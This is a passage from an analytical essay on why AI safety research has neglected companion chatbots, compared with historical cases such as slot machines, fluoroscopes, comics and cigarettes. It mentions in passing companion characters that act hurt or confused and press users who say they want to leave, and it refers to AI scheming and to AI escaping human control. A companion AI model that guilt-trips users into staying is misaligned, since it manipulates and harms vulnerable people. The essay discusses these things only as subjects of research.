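People who build AI can give little credit to work they know is important. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 53 practitioners in India, the United States and four African countries, held between May and July 2020. The interviewees built systems for serious purposes such as cancer detection and suicide prevention, and they understood that these depended on good data. Yet 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which flawed data causes problems later on. For example, some systems for detecting eye disease had been trained on clean images and failed when real images had specks of dust on them. Sambasivan and colleagues attribute much of this to incentives that favour building models over looking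 after data.

The finding is about data work rather than any particular research topic. Only nine of the 53 participants worked in universities, and the study did not set out to recruit safety researchers. The finding is still relevant to companion apps, because studying their effects takes a lot of data work, such as collecting chats from people who consent and having clinicians label the chats. A young researcher could find the topic fascinating and still avoid it because of the data work involved.

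In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) looked at what the field rewards. They read 100 of the most cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008–09 and 2018–19. Across more than 3,500 sentences, they noted every quality that a paper's authors presented as desirable.

| What the papers contained | Share of papers |
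|---|---|
| Performance as a merit | 96% |
| Quantitative evidence as a merit | 85% |
| Novelty as a merit | 77% |
| No mention of a need in society | 68% |
| No mention of possible negative effects | 98% |

None of the 100 papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. A study of users who can't stop talking to a chatbot would have looked out of place among them.

But Birhane and colleagues read only successful papers. If uncited papers stress performance just as often, that emphasis doesn't explain the others' success. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extended the approach to other parts of computer science, but left the relationship between values and citations or funding for future research. The 100 papers Birhane and colleagues read also predate ChatGPT and the rapid growth of safety research.

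If the field rewards performance and quantitative evidence, it will favour topics that can be scored quickly. A researcher can run a model on a thousand dangerous requests and report the percentage it refused, but measuring loneliness after a year of use takes longer. Prestige and measurability would then be hard to separate even in principle, because measurability would be part of what makes a topic prestigious.

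### Undone science and taboo subjects

Sociologists have another account of missing research that depends less on esteem. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) defines its title term as research that social movements or other civil groups consider valuable but that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored. David Hess, a co-author, argues that elites set the priorities of public and private funders, so knowledge that would help people challenge those elites tends not to get produced. Researchers who produce it anyway may lose standing.

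Companion apps partly fit this account. Parents and campaigners want the research, and the companies that hold the data could lose lawsuits because of it. But the concept describes a demand for research and doesn't prove that the demand is justified.

The nearest thing to evidence on taboo is one of the studies that Frickel and colleagues bring together. In 2002–03 Joanna Kempner and others interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about "forbidden knowledge", meaning work that scientists avoid because it is too contentious. The researchers said official rules held them back less often than informal ones, which they learned by seeing colleagues attacked. Some alcohol researchers avoided trials that would teach alcoholics to drink in moderation, because many Americans think abstinence is the only acceptable goal.

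A university team that wanted to study erotic role-play might well expect similar trouble. But Kempner's team chose its interviewees to show the range of such experiences, so their answers don't measure how common avoidance is. Fear of scandal is also different from contempt for a topic, since a researcher may think sexual chatbots are important and still not want the publicity.

Some undone science may be infeasible. Another case in the paper concerns chlorinated chemicals, which were too numerous for regulators to test one at a time. Chai's roughly five million user-made characters would also be too numerous to test individually. Researchers could test types of character instead, much as some environmentalists wanted regulators to treat chlorinated chemicals as a class.

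### No direct evidence from safety researchers

Nobody seems to have published surveys or interviews of safety researchers about whether and why they avoid companion apps. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who compared safety and ethics papers, say that a proper study of the two communities' incentives would require sociological and anthropological fieldwork, which they did not do. Such a study seems feasible, since the researchers Kempner interviewed had clear ideas about what was off limits in their fields.

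Their answers would need checking, because people don't always know or admit why they avoid something. *Prevention in practice*, an article about why doctors neglect preventive medicine, describes doctors who said that giving preventive advice took too long, didn't work and might offend patients. When researchers watched doctors at work, the neglect seemed to come from what the doctors valued and saw as their job. Similarly, a safety researcher may say "we can't get the data" because it sounds better than admitting to a fear of ridicule from colleagues.

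### The rival explanations

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five causes for the shortage of research on addiction and deskilling: regulation, corporate incentives, the tangibility of a harm, the ease of making progress, and industry's influence on universities. They acknowledge in a footnote that the list relies heavily on their own perception. The table combines tangibility and ease of progress, because both concern what researchers can readily measure, and adds explanations from other sources.

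| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Low status of the topic | Few papers even where the work is easy |
| Regulation | Research and tests follow legal duties |
| Corporate incentives | Companies publish a smaller share than universities |
| Industry influence on universities | Universities study what companies study |
| Concern with existential risk | Many papers on catastrophe |
| Measurability | Few papers on any harm that requires studying people |
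| No access to chat logs | Few studies of real use, but plenty of tests on models |
| Ethics approval | Few studies of minors or sexual content, more of adults |
| Division of labour | Few papers at AI conferences, more in other fields |

The order of events gives some support to regulation as an explanation. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests in October 2025, a month after the FTC sent out its questions. But the Raine family had sued in August, so OpenAI may have been responding to the lawsuit or to bad publicity. Regulation is also a poor explanation for tests on weapons and cyberattacks, because the safety frameworks that cover them came out of companies' internal design processes, as Silva and Oduro note.

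Corporate incentives are a plausible cause. Strauss and colleagues argue that logs showing manipulation would expose a company to lawsuits, so companies have good reason not to publish such findings. The most obvious prediction is that companies would give "behavioral" risks a smaller share of their papers than universities do, but both gave them about the same small share.

Industry's influence could explain why the two shares are so similar. Chalkidis and Søgaard think academics follow companies' priorities because companies have the computing power and hire much of the talent. Birhane and colleagues found that the share of highly cited papers with a corporate author rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19. But almost any result will fit this explanation if a low share at companies counts as evidence of corporate incentives and an equal share among academics counts as evidence of corporate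 influence. A fairer test would compare academics who take industry money with similar academics who don't.

Lack of access to logs explains one part of the gap well. Strauss and colleagues point out that only companies can see how their products behave across all their users, or read internal incident reports. Outsiders therefore can't easily estimate how often companion apps do serious harm. But anyone can give an open-weight model a persona and test whether it pleads with a user who wants to leave. Machine-learning researchers routinely run tests like this, so missing logs can't be why their conferences publish so few tests of companions.

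The difficulty of getting ethics approval might also explain part of the gap, but not the shortage of tests on models, which need no human participants. Universities usually require extra safeguards for research on minors, and studying sexual chats raises obvious privacy problems. The long trials and the Character.AI surveys all recruited adults, while two of the studies of teenagers relied on their Reddit and Discord posts. One would expect this pattern if approval were an obstacle, though no one seems to have counted the projects that ethics boards delayed or refused.

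Division of labour best fits where the research appears, since most companion studies are in psychology and human-computer interaction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe arrangements in which one group works on fairness and another on alignment, and warn that both can neglect the problems they share. But division of labour does not explain why psychologists ended up studying companion apps. They may have the right skills, or AI researchers may have considered the subject beneath them, in which case prestige would be part of the explanation.

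Habit may matter as well. In *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021) found that the best predictor of a disease's funding in 2019 was its funding in 2008. Once they accounted for earlier funding, disease burden made no significant difference. AI safety is much younger. Silva and Oduro counted 34 conference papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, so most of the field's research had no long-established budget behind it. But newcomers learn from existing papers and reuse existing tests, which could preserve the early choice of topics even if no one thinks about prestige.

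### Catastrophe, deskilling and games

Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count were mainly about catastrophe. If prestige came from studying dramatic dangers, that share should be large. Researchers' preference for what they can measure on a model helps to explain why there are so few papers on either catastrophe or companion chatbots. Nearly all the safety papers use automated metrics, 37.6% analyse a model's internal workings, and hardly any study people.

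This counts against the idea that safety researchers neglect companions because catastrophe is more glamorous, but it is weaker evidence against other versions of the prestige explanation. Status may come from technical difficulty, for example, which would explain the abundance of interpretability papers. Part of Strauss and colleagues' argument about existential risk also survives. They think researchers learned from this philosophy to look for danger inside the model, which could produce many technical papers that never mention extinction. They support this with a history of ideas and institutions, which doesn't show why particular researchers chose their topics.

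The measurability explanation also doesn't clearly explain why papers on scheming are rare, since researchers can test a model for scheming without studying any people. Models before 2025 may have seldom schemed well enough to be worth testing. If so, the number of papers should climb steeply as models improve. Counting the papers from 2026 and 2027 could test this.

Deskilling provides a cleaner comparison. Studying whether students or doctors lose skills by relying on AI isn't embarrassing, but measuring the loss requires people and time. If embarrassment were the main obstacle, there should be more papers on deskilling than on addiction, yet Chalkidis and Søgaard found even fewer. The numbers are tiny, so this is only a hint that difficulty of measurement explains the gap better than embarrassment does.

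The history of AI also shows that researchers don't look down on entertainment as such. Programs that mastered games such as chess and Go brought their makers enormous prestige. Improvement is easier to see in Go than in role-play, because a game of Go ends with a winner and role-play doesn't.

Research on human genes shows that this effect can be strong, but it may not fully explain the pattern. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, could predict how many papers had been published on each gene using a small set of its chemical, physical and biological properties and what was known about related genes in laboratory organisms. Dunham (2018), in *Human genes*, calls this the street light effect, in which people search where it is easiest to look.

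However, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* reports that neglected genes often turn up in experiments that measure thousands of genes at once, but scientists drop them when they summarise and write up the results. Difficulty of detection can't explain this loss, because the instruments had already measured the genes, though they may still have been harder to follow up. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* likewise attributes the bias to both social factors and the practical difficulty of experiments.

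### How to separate prestige from measurability

Nobody seems to have run a study of AI safety that separates the effect of prestige from that of ease of measurement. Such a study could compare many topics, including low-prestige ones that are easy to measure and high-prestige ones that are hard to measure.

| | Researchers can test the model alone | Researchers must study people |
|---|---|---|
| Probably higher status | Does the model explain how to make a weapon? | Do doctors lose skills by relying on it? |
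| Probably lower status | Does a companion make users feel guilty for leaving? | Do users become dependent over a year? |

The most informative comparison is between doctors' skills and the guilt-inducing companion. Doctors' skills should attract more papers relative to their use and harm if prestige matters more than measurability, and the companion should attract more if measurability matters more.

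Researchers would have to measure status separately, because guessing it from the number of papers would be circular. They could copy Album and Westin and ask safety researchers to rate, from 1 to 9, how much esteem most colleagues would give someone who worked on each topic. Other people, who don't see those ratings, would score how easily a researcher could test each topic on a model. The study could then fit an equation such as:

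log(expected papers) = a + b × status + c × measurability + d × use

If b were clearly above zero, it would mean that higher-status topics attract more papers than lower-status topics that are equally measurable and widely used. The status ratings should predate the papers, since a topic can also gain status by becoming popular. If the correlation between status and measurability were 0.7, the study would need about twice as many topics to estimate b as precisely as it could with no correlation.

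An experiment would give stronger evidence. Researchers could write an abstract about a chatbot that discourages users from ending a conversation, and randomly vary whether the chatbot is a companion or an office assistant and whether the findings come from an automated test or a month-long study of users. About 350 reviewers, each reading one version, would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations for either factor.

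Lower scores for the companion versions would suggest that reviewers are responding to the topic, while lower scores for the user studies would suggest that they are responding to the method. Reviewers might mark the companion versions down because they think the problem matters less, rather than because it has low prestige, so the experiment should ask separately how important the problem is and how colleagues would regard someone who worked on it.

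Real submissions could show at what stage companion papers drop out, as the study of genes did. ICLR, another of the main machine-learning conferences, publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. If it receives many companion papers and rejects an unusual share of them, the reviews might show why. If it receives hardly any, researchers are choosing other topics before they submit, and only they can explain why.

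## Past technologies: dismissed uses that did harm and some that did not

People who think researchers look down on companion apps often point out that experts have dismissed popular pastimes before, and that some of those pastimes went on to ruin lives. People who think the alarm is overdone cite novels, radio and comic books, which experts panicked about even though the children turned out fine. Either side can make its list of examples persuasive by leaving out the other's.

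It is fairer to ask in every case whether experts at the time dismissed the use or feared it, and whether serious harm followed.

| | Little harm shown | Serious harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | Social chat on the telephone | Slot machines, shoe-fitting fluoroscopes |
| Feared | Comic books | Cigarettes |

Social media doesn't fit in the table because people have both mocked and feared it, and researchers still disagree about how much harm it does. "Experts" is a loose term here that covers casino managers, telephone executives, psychiatrists and temperance campaigners, some of whom were judging a use's commercial value rather than its safety.

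### Slot machines

Until the mid-1980s, table games such as blackjack and craps dominated American casinos. Slot machines stood in hallways and near the lifts, usually with nowhere to sit, and gave the women who came with "real" gamblers something to do. First Things' *The Triumph of One-Armed Bandits* quotes this description from anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's study of machine gambling, *Addiction by Design* (2012). By the late 1990s, the machines had moved to the best positions on the floor and earned twice as much as all the table games combined.

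Gambling machines now bring in 65% to 80% of gambling income in many states, according to the State of Nebraska (2023). In Iowa, about 15,000 machines took more than $16 billion in bets in roughly a year, or over $1 million each. Much of that was winnings that players bet again, so they lost far less.

Design contributed to the growth. In an article for a London School of Economics magazine, Schüll describes low-stakes games that take players' money slowly while paying out steady small wins. The industry's lobby group said that addiction lies in people, not machines. Meanwhile, speakers at trade conferences discussed how to turn casual gamblers into regular ones, and a panel at the 2005 trade show was titled "Build a Better Mousetrap". Gambling also moved closer to home. *Why Casinos Matter* (2013), a report critical of the industry, says that as regional casinos opened, people went from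 visiting a casino on holiday once or twice a year to visiting once or twice a month.

Most gambling customers come to no harm, but a few play a great deal. GambleAware (2016), a British charity, published an analysis of tracked casino play. The large majority of customers visited very occasionally, often only once, but more than 1,200 gambled on more than 100 occasions in 2014. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, estimated in 2010 that problem gamblers accounted for about 40% of spending on gaming machines, though it thought the figure could be from 22% to 60%.

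Gambling machines may also lead to gambling disorder faster than other forms of gambling. In 2002 the researchers Robert Breen and Mark Zimmerman reported that gamblers in treatment who mainly played machines had developed a disorder about a year after they began to play regularly, compared with three and a half years for other gamblers. The group was small and the patients gave dates from memory, so the ratio may be off.

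The case of slot machines fits the critics' argument imperfectly. Casino managers underrated the machines as a business, but that is little evidence that anyone thought them safe. Outside casinos, many people feared them. New York's mayor, Fiorello La Guardia, smashed slot machines with a sledgehammer in front of photographers in 1934, mainly because they made money for gangsters, and Congress restricted shipping them between states in 1951. Psychiatrists had recognised pathological gambling as a disorder by 1980, before the machines became dominant. In 1999 a federal commission on gambling recommended a pause in its expansion, and the states ignored the recommendation. By then the problem was no longer expert disdain, since legislatures had turned to machine gambling in the recession of the early 1990s to raise revenue without raising taxes.

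### X-rays in the shoe shop

A shoe-fitting fluoroscope was a wooden cabinet with an X-ray tube in its base. A child stood on it in new shoes, and the child, a parent and the shop assistant each looked through a viewer at the bones of the feet inside the shoes. ORAU, an American research organisation, says in *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope (ca. 1930-1940)* that Jacob Lowe, a Boston doctor, has the strongest claim to the invention. He showed it to shoe retailers in 1920. By the early 1950s, about 10,000 were operating in the United States, 3,000 in Britain and 1,000 in Canada.

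The shoe-fitting fluoroscope was supposed to improve the fit, but Duffin and Hayter (2000) call it "an elaborate form of advertising designed to sell shoes" in *Baring the Sole*, the standard history. Shops put it on a specially lit platform and marketed it especially to mothers.

In 1946 the American Standards Association recommended that feet receive no more than 2 roentgens (R, a unit of X-ray exposure) in a five-second viewing, and that children have no more than 12 viewings a year. But the usual timer setting was 20 seconds, so the table converts ORAU's figures to that length.

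| Source of the figure | Exposure of the feet in 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| 1946 standard, at the same rate for 20 seconds | 8 R |
| Surveys in the late 1940s | 7–14 R |
| Detroit survey, 1948 | 5–25 R |
| Charles Williams's tests of 12 machines, 1949 | 10–116 R |

All of Williams's readings exceeded the standard's rate, as did more than 60% of machines in the wider surveys. Williams also measured radiation ten feet in front of the cabinet, where other customers might be waiting.

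The documented harm fell mostly on people who worked with the machines. Assistants put their hands in the beam to squeeze the shoe. One who had used a machine 10 to 20 times a day for ten years developed dermatitis, and a shoe model was burned so badly that she lost her leg. ORAU found no reported injuries to customers. Some customers may have developed cancer decades later, but nobody followed them up, and a few extra cases among millions of shoppers would be impossible to detect now. The machine therefore belongs among the harmful cases because it injured staff and because of the radiation doses, not because of any count of injured children.

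The evidence that experts dismissed it is also thin. One much-repeated story comes from a 1978 letter by a man who had by chance met Clarence Karrer, an early builder of the machines. According to the letter, radiologists asked Karrer to stop selling the machines because they "lowered the dignity of the profession of radiology." If true, this would be a good example of experts putting their status ahead of safety, since the radiologists' complaint was about their image.

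The evidence for inattention is stronger. According to Wisconsin 101's *The Rise and Fall of Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscopes*, scientists understood the dangers of excessive radiation fairly well in theory, but no data on exposure in shoe shops appeared until the late 1940s, about 28 years after Lowe's demonstration. The wait for Character.AI's first substantial risk assessment was much shorter, at 31 months.

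Regulation sped up once the measurements existed. Milwaukee regulated the machines in 1950, Pennsylvania became the first state to ban them in 1957, and 34 states had bans by 1960, by the Wisconsin Historical Society's count. By then the machines put off more well-informed customers than they attracted, so shops had little reason to resist. Britain was slower: its Medical Research Council asked shops in 1958 to stop using them except for orthopaedic prescriptions, but National Museums Scotland dates the phasing out to the 1970s.

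The early standards may have prolonged the fad. Manufacturers asked an organization of industrial hygienists for uniform guidance and received it in 1950. They could then advertise that their machines complied. A magazine for parents had already given one model its seal of commendation.

### Gossip on the telephone

The telephone shows that a use can look frivolous to experts and be harmless. The sociologist Claude Fischer set out the history in a 1988 article, *Touch Someone*, and later in a book, *America Calling*. According to Fischer (1990), the telephone's promoters saw it as a descendant of the telegraph and expected people to use it for short, useful messages. Customers used it to socialise in spite of the industry.

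Early advertisements presented the telephone as a tool for business and for running a household. *Why Social Media Is Like The Telephone Circa 1915* (Rourke, 2009) describes a 1910 advertisement that recommended the telephone for arranging holiday gatherings but did not suggest using it to pass on greetings. Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn’t the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* quotes a critic who objected to the "exchange of twaddle between foolish women." In 1909 a telephone manager surveyed calls and classed 30% of them as "idle gossip", lasting seven and a half minutes each on average.

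Telephone companies had a financial reason to disapprove of social calls. Where customers paid a flat rate for local service, a long chat tied up the line and earned nothing extra. By 1923 one of the Bell companies had changed its mind and decided that it was selling the voices of friends and relatives, which it called "more vital than distance, speed or accuracy". A low opinion of a use can evidently change quite fast when the use is profitable.

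In 1926 an education committee of the Knights of Columbus, a Catholic organisation, proposed debating whether the telephone broke up home life and the custom of visiting friends. According to Smithsonian magazine, studies by the middle of the century found no sign that the telephone had reduced social contact, and in some, people with telephones wrote more letters than people without. Sociable people are more likely to get a telephone, so this can't prove that telephones made anyone more sociable, but a large drop in visiting would have been easy to notice.

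Social chat by telephone has a clean record, but swindlers took to the telephone early and still use it. Researchers looking for the telephone's dangerous use in 1910 would have done better to study calls from strangers than gossip between friends.

### Comic books and Wertham's notes

By the early 1950s, more than 90% of American children and more than 80% of teenagers read comic books, according to market-survey figures in *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*, from the University of Illinois News Bureau. Teachers, judges and women's groups had campaigned against the goriest comics for years when the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent* in 1954. Wertham used case studies of young patients to argue that comics contributed to delinquency. The *New York Times* praised the book. A Senate subcommittee held televised hearings on the subject that year, and the frightened publishers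 adopted a strict code of self-censorship.

Wertham's papers became widely available to researchers in 2010. Carol Tilley, who teaches library science at Illinois, compared his case notes with the book and concluded in a 2012 article that he had "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence" (quoted in SF Encyclopedia, *Wertham, Fredric*).

- Wertham presented one boy of 13 as a devotee of *Batman* and linked this to the boy's sexual abuse of a younger child. The notes said that the boy preferred *Superman* and war comics, and that the other child had previously assaulted him.
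- A 15-year-old called Carlisle appeared in the book as what looked like five different boys. Wertham left out Carlisle's remark that films had taught him a lot about robbery.
- Wertham blamed comics for the truancy of Dorothy, who was 13, without mentioning her gang membership, her reading disability or that she had run away from home. Wertham had never met her. She was a colleague's patient.

Tilley (2013) adds, in an account of the archive visit, that some of the evidence was unaltered. Even if all of it had been unaltered, it could not have supported Wertham's conclusion. If 90% of children read comics, about 90% of delinquents will have read them too, whether or not comics have any effect. Wertham needed a group of similar children who didn't read comics, and there were hardly any. The same problem will arise with chatbots if nearly all teenagers use them.

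Experts at the time did not agree that comic books were harmful. Wertham, the most vocal of them, believed they were, but the sociologist Frederic Thrasher argued in 1949 that comics were a scapegoat and that Wertham's claims lacked proper research.

Exposing Wertham showed that the most influential evidence against comics was worthless, but it didn't prove that comics were harmless. Still, adolescent aggression did not disappear after publishers cleaned up their comics, and nobody has since produced good evidence that comics did lasting damage to a generation in which almost everyone read them.

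### Cigarettes

Opponents of cigarettes were right about the danger long before they had good evidence for it. The temperance campaigner Lucy Page Gaston founded an anti-cigarette league in Chicago in 1899 and taught that smoking led boys to drink, crime and ruin. Henry Ford's 1914 pamphlet against cigarettes, *The Case Against the Little White Slaver*, printed a letter from Thomas Edison. Edison thought the burning paper gave off a poison that permanently damaged the brain, and he refused to employ cigarette smokers.

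About fifteen states banned cigarette sales at some point, and Kansas repealed the last of these bans in 1927. By then smoking was fashionable and anti-smoking campaigners looked like cranks.

Several studies published in 1950 gave strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. In one, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer in London hospitals with 649 similar men who had other illnesses. Only 2 of the cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. By then American adults were smoking an average of more than 4,000 cigarettes a year, up from about 54 in 1900. US health authorities have since estimated that smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year.

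Someone sorting these cases in 1927 would have grouped cigarettes with comic books, as a harmless pleasure that moralists had overreacted to. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, and few people had yet smoked heavily for that long. The reliability of the two-question table therefore depends on when someone fills it in, and "little harm shown" can't mean much yet for a product as new as the companion chatbot.

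The campaigners' moral tone made them easy to ignore, and Edison's theory about cigarette paper was wrong. But they had noticed that smokers found it very hard to stop, an important observation that Ford put in the title of the pamphlet. Such observations can be sound even when the explanations that come with them are wrong.

Gottlieb and Daynard (2022), in *Casinos*, argue that casinos, like the tobacco and opioid industries, have a business model that depends on addiction, and that they may soon face similar pressure from courts and lawmakers.

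### Social media, the contested case

People dismissed Twitter as trivial, as they had the telephone. In August 2009 a market research firm, Pear Analytics, sorted 2,000 tweets and classified about 40% of them as "pointless babble", much as the telephone manager had done with calls a century earlier. That year Rourke expected complaints about social media to fade as those about the telephone had. Instead, critics went from calling social media trivial to blaming it for depression in teenagers.

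In the US government's regular survey of high-school students, the share of girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021. Smartphones and social media spread over the same years, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the rise, because other things changed too and the pandemic affected the 2021 figure.

The best evidence for harm comes from Facebook's early days, when it opened to one American college after another. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. If 15% of students were over some threshold for depression and everyone's symptoms worsened by that much, about 17% would then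 be over it, assuming a normal distribution. That is one extra student in every 50. The study covers college students and a much simpler Facebook, so it doesn't directly show how current apps affect 13-year-olds.

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied in 2022 that this average combined social media with television and games, and girls with boys, and that the link between social media and poor mental health among girls was considerably stronger. Both analyses rely on correlations, which can't show whether the technology use or the poor mental health came first.

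Experiments have not settled the argument. Christopher Ferguson's 2024 review combined 27 of them, many of which asked people to cut down on social media, and found an average effect that could easily be zero. Haidt and a colleague objected that the review mixed breaks of a day or less with breaks of several weeks, and that the longer breaks seemed to help. Much of this dispute is about which people, uses and time periods to average over. The companion-app trials have the same problem, since they measured small average effects in adults over a few weeks.

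In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. According to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social* (2026), the jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. The award was $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July.

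The verdict concerns one person, so it doesn't contradict findings of an average effect near zero, and we can't infer from it how many other users have suffered in the same way.

### Why each new technology restarts the alarm

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) explains why these episodes resemble one another. Orben compares psychologists who study new technologies to Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must forever roll a boulder up a hill and watch it roll back down, and divides the cycle into four stages.

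1. A technology spreads quickly and takes up young people's free time. Adults connect it with some social change that already worries them, such as delinquency or depression.
2. Politicians win attention by promising to act, and hand the search for a solution to scientists.
3. The scientists have no shared theory to build on, so they start again from a crude question, such as whether the technology harms children. Only later do they ask which children, which content and which way the cause runs.
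4. Before they have useful answers, a newer technology arrives and the public's attention moves to it.

Radio is one of Orben's examples. Americans owned 6,000 sets in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, reported that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared their listening to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Many parents today would rather their child listened to a radio play than used a phone.

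Orben's account does not fit well with the idea that researchers avoid popular pastimes because they lack prestige. In psychology, studying a feared technology brings funding, publicity and prestige, and the leading journals publish a good deal of research on social media. Apparently, studying a topic seen as frivolous stops being bad for a researcher's career once parents are frightened. If companion apps follow the same course, the research will come late and in a rush, which fits the sudden activity of 2026. It may also repeat work that psychologists did on television.

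To avoid this, Orben recommends that studies specify the particular use, the people concerned, the period, the size of the effect and the direction of causation. The question "Do companion apps harm teenagers?" specifies almost none of these. "Does nightly romantic role-play change how often shy 15-year-olds see their friends over the next six months?" is much closer to one that a study can answer. The University of Cambridge reports that Orben and a colleague have since argued in *Science* that research on digital harms is still stuck in a "failing cycle", too slow for governments to hold companies to account.

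Speed matters because a technology gets harder to change as people come to depend on it, a point Orben takes from David Collingridge, a theorist of technology policy. Shops could drop the fluoroscope within a few years because they could sell shoes without it, but states that rely on taxes from slot machines have a strong reason to keep the machines.

The cycle describes how people react to a technology but can't show what the technology does, because the same four stages could occur around a dangerous product. Orben's examples are mostly media, such as novels, radio, comics, television and video games, and Orben accepts that some harmful technology is bound to come along eventually. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a critique of psychology's suspicion of technology, makes the stronger claim that history has repeatedly shown early concerns to be exaggerated and then wrong, which is hard to maintain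 given the history of cigarettes.

How much people fear a technology also doesn't show whether it is harmful. In *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler study how personal experience affects which technologies adults think endanger young people. They expressly make no claim about whether any of those technologies does. If adults fear whatever is unfamiliar, they will fear harmful and harmless new technologies alike.

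### What the harmful cases have in common

Critics of companion apps tend to point to three features: people use the product repeatedly, the company earns most from its heaviest users, and no public body is responsible for preventing the harm. The harmless cases share some of these apparent warning signs.

| Case | Repeated exposure | Heavy users bring in more money | Body responsible for the harm |
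|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | Yes | Yes | Gambling regulators, long concerned mainly with crime and honest play |
| Fluoroscopes | Staff daily, customers occasionally | No | None until the late 1940s |
| Cigarettes | Yes | Yes | None for decades |
| Telephone chat | Yes | Not at flat local rates | Regulators concerned mainly with prices and service |
| Comic books | Yes | Only partly | None before the 1954 code |
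| Social media | Yes | Yes, through advertising | No dedicated US regulator |

Repeated exposure hardly distinguishes the harmful uses from the harmless ones, since people also gossiped on the telephone and read comics constantly. It matters only if each exposure does some damage, as it did for the assistant with her hands in the beam. The lack of a responsible body doesn't distinguish them well either. It better explains why a harm lasted than why it began, and slot machines did harm even though they had regulators all along.

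Revenue from heavy users is a better predictor of harm. Slot machines and cigarettes depended on it, while local telephone calls brought in little of it. Comics earned less from heavy readers than their popularity suggests, because children swapped and resold most of them. A boy who read fifty a month might have paid for ten (an invented figure). But the fluoroscope did harm without making money from anyone's repeated use, and long-distance calls, which companies charged for by the minute, did not cause widespread harm to callers. Companion apps differ in how much they earn from heavy use. A flat subscription resembles the flat rate for local calls, while advertising and in-app purchases bring the company more money for every extra hour.

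A fourth feature may be more useful: whether there was an independent reason to expect damage. Scientists knew that X-rays injure tissue before shoe shops installed X-ray machines, and it is obvious that a person who keeps gambling against the house will lose money. Wertham's theory had no comparable support. Researchers can look for such a reason before injuries appear, and some of this work already exists for chatbots, such as the experiments on sycophancy.

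### How little six cases can prove

Leaving social media aside, two of the three dismissed uses did serious harm, as did one of the two feared uses. Five cases are too few for this difference to mean anything. Even the strongest possible pattern, with all three dismissed uses harmful and both feared uses harmless, would occur one time in ten if three harmful outcomes were assigned at random among the five cases.

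The way people choose cases is a bigger problem than the number of cases. People remember stories in which experts laughed at something that went on to kill people, or panicked over something harmless, but hardly anyone retells the story of a pastime that experts ignored and that hurt nobody. To use invented numbers, suppose experts had dismissed 1,000 popular uses of new technology and 50 had turned out to be harmful. If writers remembered 40 of the harmful uses and only 5 of the rest, 89% of their examples would be harmful, although only 5% of all the dismissed uses were. Sexual deepfakes could be added to the list of neglected harms, but the same bias would apply, since people know about them because of the harm.

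The label "dismissed" is also uncertain. Casino managers saw the slot machine as a sideline, while La Guardia saw it as a menace. The fluoroscope counts as dismissed mostly because nobody measured it for 28 years. Hindsight also makes it easy to pick the quotation that makes the experts look most foolish.

A better study would start from a list compiled for some other purpose, such as every new gadget and amusement in a mail-order catalogue from 1930. One group of researchers would read what experts wrote about each item in its first ten years and rate how dismissive or fearful the experts were. A second group, without seeing those ratings, would look for evidence of harm over the following fifty years. Most of the products probably neither worried nor hurt anyone, and both sides' histories leave such cases out.

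## How much attention these uses should get

A funder can't learn from the record of earlier technologies whether the next grant would do more good on companion apps or elsewhere. If it would do more good elsewhere, an attention ratio below 1 isn't a failing.

### The case for putting catastrophe first

People who think companion apps should get a smaller share of research attention usually argue that other dangers could be worse. An engineered pandemic, or an AI system that escapes human control, could kill people who have never used a chatbot. If everyone died, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. By contrast, OpenAI could withdraw a version of ChatGPT that flattered users within days.

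Few researchers seem to work on such dangers. Only 28 of the 2,182 narrow safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count were mainly about them. Meanwhile, psychologists, regulators, courts and lawmakers are already dealing with companion apps. A safety researcher who switches from studying scheming to studying loneliness gives up work that very few people can do for work that thousands of psychologists could do.

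Users can also leave. Someone who dislikes Replika can delete it, but nobody can opt out of a pandemic.

This last point is weaker than it looks, because the people an app harms most may find it hardest to leave. Pandit, Rauh and colleagues (2026) report in the policy brief *AI Companions* that when a tester said they planned to stop using an app, the characters often acted hurt or confused and asked for a justification. The point about other institutions is stronger, though those institutions were slow to study Character.AI.

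### Two grants compared

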